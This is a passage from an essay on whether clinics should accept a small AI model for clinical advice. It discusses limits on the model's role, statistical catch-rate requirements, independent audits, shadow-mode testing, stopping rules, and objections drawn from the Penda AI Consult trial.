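If the doctor writes her own list of diagnoses first, as Amoei and colleagues recommend, and the model may only add to it, she does not lose a diagnosis because the model missed it. AI Consult works in much the same order, since the model comments on what the clinician has written. The doctor could still put less effort into her list because she expects the model to complete it, so the clinic would have to check that her lists do not get worse.

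The same restriction should apply to urgency. The model may suggest seeing a patient sooner, but never later. Wrong suggestions then waste time and tests instead of delaying treatment, although the waste can be large. O'Sullivan and colleagues warn that AMIE's detailed suggestions could lead to unnecessary tests. Marking a case as urgent when it isn't also makes another patient wait. A patient who may need immediate treatment should not wait for the model.

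With these restrictions, a small model could be acceptable in a department that has no access to a larger one. Doubtful suggestions would be easier to justify than in most uses, because the doctor would already have committed to her own list of diagnoses and could treat any addition as something to rule out. Many unlikely diagnoses would still waste her time, so the department should limit how many the model can add.

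### What to require before accepting the trade

The three cases differ mainly in what the clinician can check and what she can do without the model. A clinic should therefore decide separately for each kind of output whether the trade is acceptable, starting with what the clinician will check it against, such as the transcript, a guideline passage, a table or a measurement she can take at the bedside. If she has only her own judgement, the clinic should not assume that review will catch any errors until it has measured how many review catches.

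A clinic can calculate the catch rate its staff need from the two models' error rates, and should compare it with the lower end of the 95% interval for their measured rate. Suppose staff need to catch 64% of errors for the small model to match a larger one. If they caught 64 of 100 planted errors in a test, there would be about an even chance that their true rate was too low. They would have to catch about 74 for the lower end of the interval to reach 64%. Staff who fail a separate test on serious errors should not use the model for outputs where such errors can occur, however well they do on average.

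People with no stake in the system should grade the model's outputs. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's own quality team audited 99 outputs from the first version of AI Consult and rated none harmful. Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from the same network later in 2024, and the physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%. If that had been the true rate in the first audit, the chance of finding none in 99 would have been about one in 3,000, so the two groups must have applied different standards or looked at different kinds of output. Either way, a clinic that relied on the first audit would have badly underestimated its risk.

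Penda also developed a way to test a system before it can affect anyone. In *shadow mode*, the model processes real visits and saves its advice, but clinicians never see it. A clinic could run a small model in shadow mode for several weeks and have experts compare its advice with what clinicians decided. This would show how often the model could have corrected or misled them. It would not measure the catch rate, because the clinicians would have no advice to review.

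Staff need enough time to review outputs on an ordinary day. The median consultation in the Penda trial lasted 11 minutes, so a review of two or three minutes would take up a large part of it. The clinic should decide how many outputs one person can review in a shift. When the queue exceeds that number, it should switch the model off for some patients instead of asking staff to read faster. The model saves time only if it shortens drafting by more than the review takes. Even with AMIE, cardiologists reported a delay in 18.7% of cases.

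Whether the trade is acceptable also depends on how late a mistake can be corrected. A doctor can send a corrected discharge summary the next morning but cannot take back an injection. Before any irreversible step, the clinician needs a check that does not depend on the model, such as a table or a second person. The model's output also has to arrive early enough to be useful. Penda first considered checking the record when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Penda therefore moved the check to when the clinician finished each field.

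The clinic also needs a fallback for when the system refuses or breaks down, and it should test this by running some sessions without the model. If the fallback doesn't work in practice, every refusal will have worse consequences than the clinic assumed. Sessions without the model would also help show whether relying on automated reasoning is eroding clinicians' skills, a possibility the Penda trial raises.

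Finally, someone needs the authority to stop the system. The Penda trial had an independent board that reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the trial. A clinic can also set a numerical rule in advance. If it will accept one serious uncaught error per 1,000 outputs, it could stop the system when it finds four in the first 1,000. About 2% of the time, this rule would wrongly stop a system that just met the standard. About three quarters of the time, it would stop a system with five times the accepted error rate. Reviewers have already missed these errors, so a second person has to look for them. If the system may have contributed to a death, the clinic should suspend it at once, whatever the error count.

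### Three objections

One objection to weighing harm this way is that an average doesn't show which patients are harmed. The clinic may get the savings and most patients slightly better care, while patients with rare diseases get worse care. In a hypothetical example, a model reduces the error rate from 10% to 8% for the 95% of patients with ordinary problems and raises it from 20% to 40% for the other 5%. The average error rate falls from 10.5% to 9.6%, but errors become twice as common in the smaller group.

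This objection is sound even if the model improves outcomes on average. The clinic should compare the model with the alternative separately for groups it can identify in advance, such as newborns or patients who speak a minority language, and should not use the model for any group it makes worse off. These comparisons will not protect patients whose conditions nobody recognises as rare until too late, but the clinic can at least tell them that it uses a model. Participants in the Penda trial learned this when they gave consent, so telling patients is practical even in busy clinics. Savings should count in favour of the trade only if the clinic spends them on something that benefits patients.

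A second objection is that some errors are unacceptable however rare they are, and that no number of better discharge summaries can justify killing a baby with a wrong dose. This cannot work as a limit on outcomes, because nurses using dosing tables also sometimes give fatal doses. A clinic that barred every option carrying that risk would have to stop treating newborns.

A ban works much better as a limit on methods. A clinic can forbid the model to choose doses, whatever its measured error rate, if the clinic has another way to choose them. Such a rule makes sense because the clinic's estimates of rare harms are too uncertain to justify small exceptions, and because people who want to use a system tend to choose favourable estimates. But a ban is hard to defend if it leaves the patient with something worse, so the clinic has to provide the alternative together with the ban.

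The third objection is that refusing help, or waiting for a perfect model, also harms people. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer at Penda who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, a sign of a possible heart defect, and credited AI Consult with helping her find the problem. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the defect. Cases like this are probably common where care is poor. According to research cited in the Penda trial, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system.

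That is a strong argument against demanding that a model make no errors, but a weaker one for using any particular model. The same clinics also received harmful recommendations, and cases where both the clinician and the model miss an infant's defect don't reach reporters. The tool in the story was a large cloud model, and even so, the trial could not show that it reduced treatment failures. Because waiting can also harm patients, a clinic that has no other help should start testing a small model soon, in shadow mode and on tasks where a wrong answer is easy to see.
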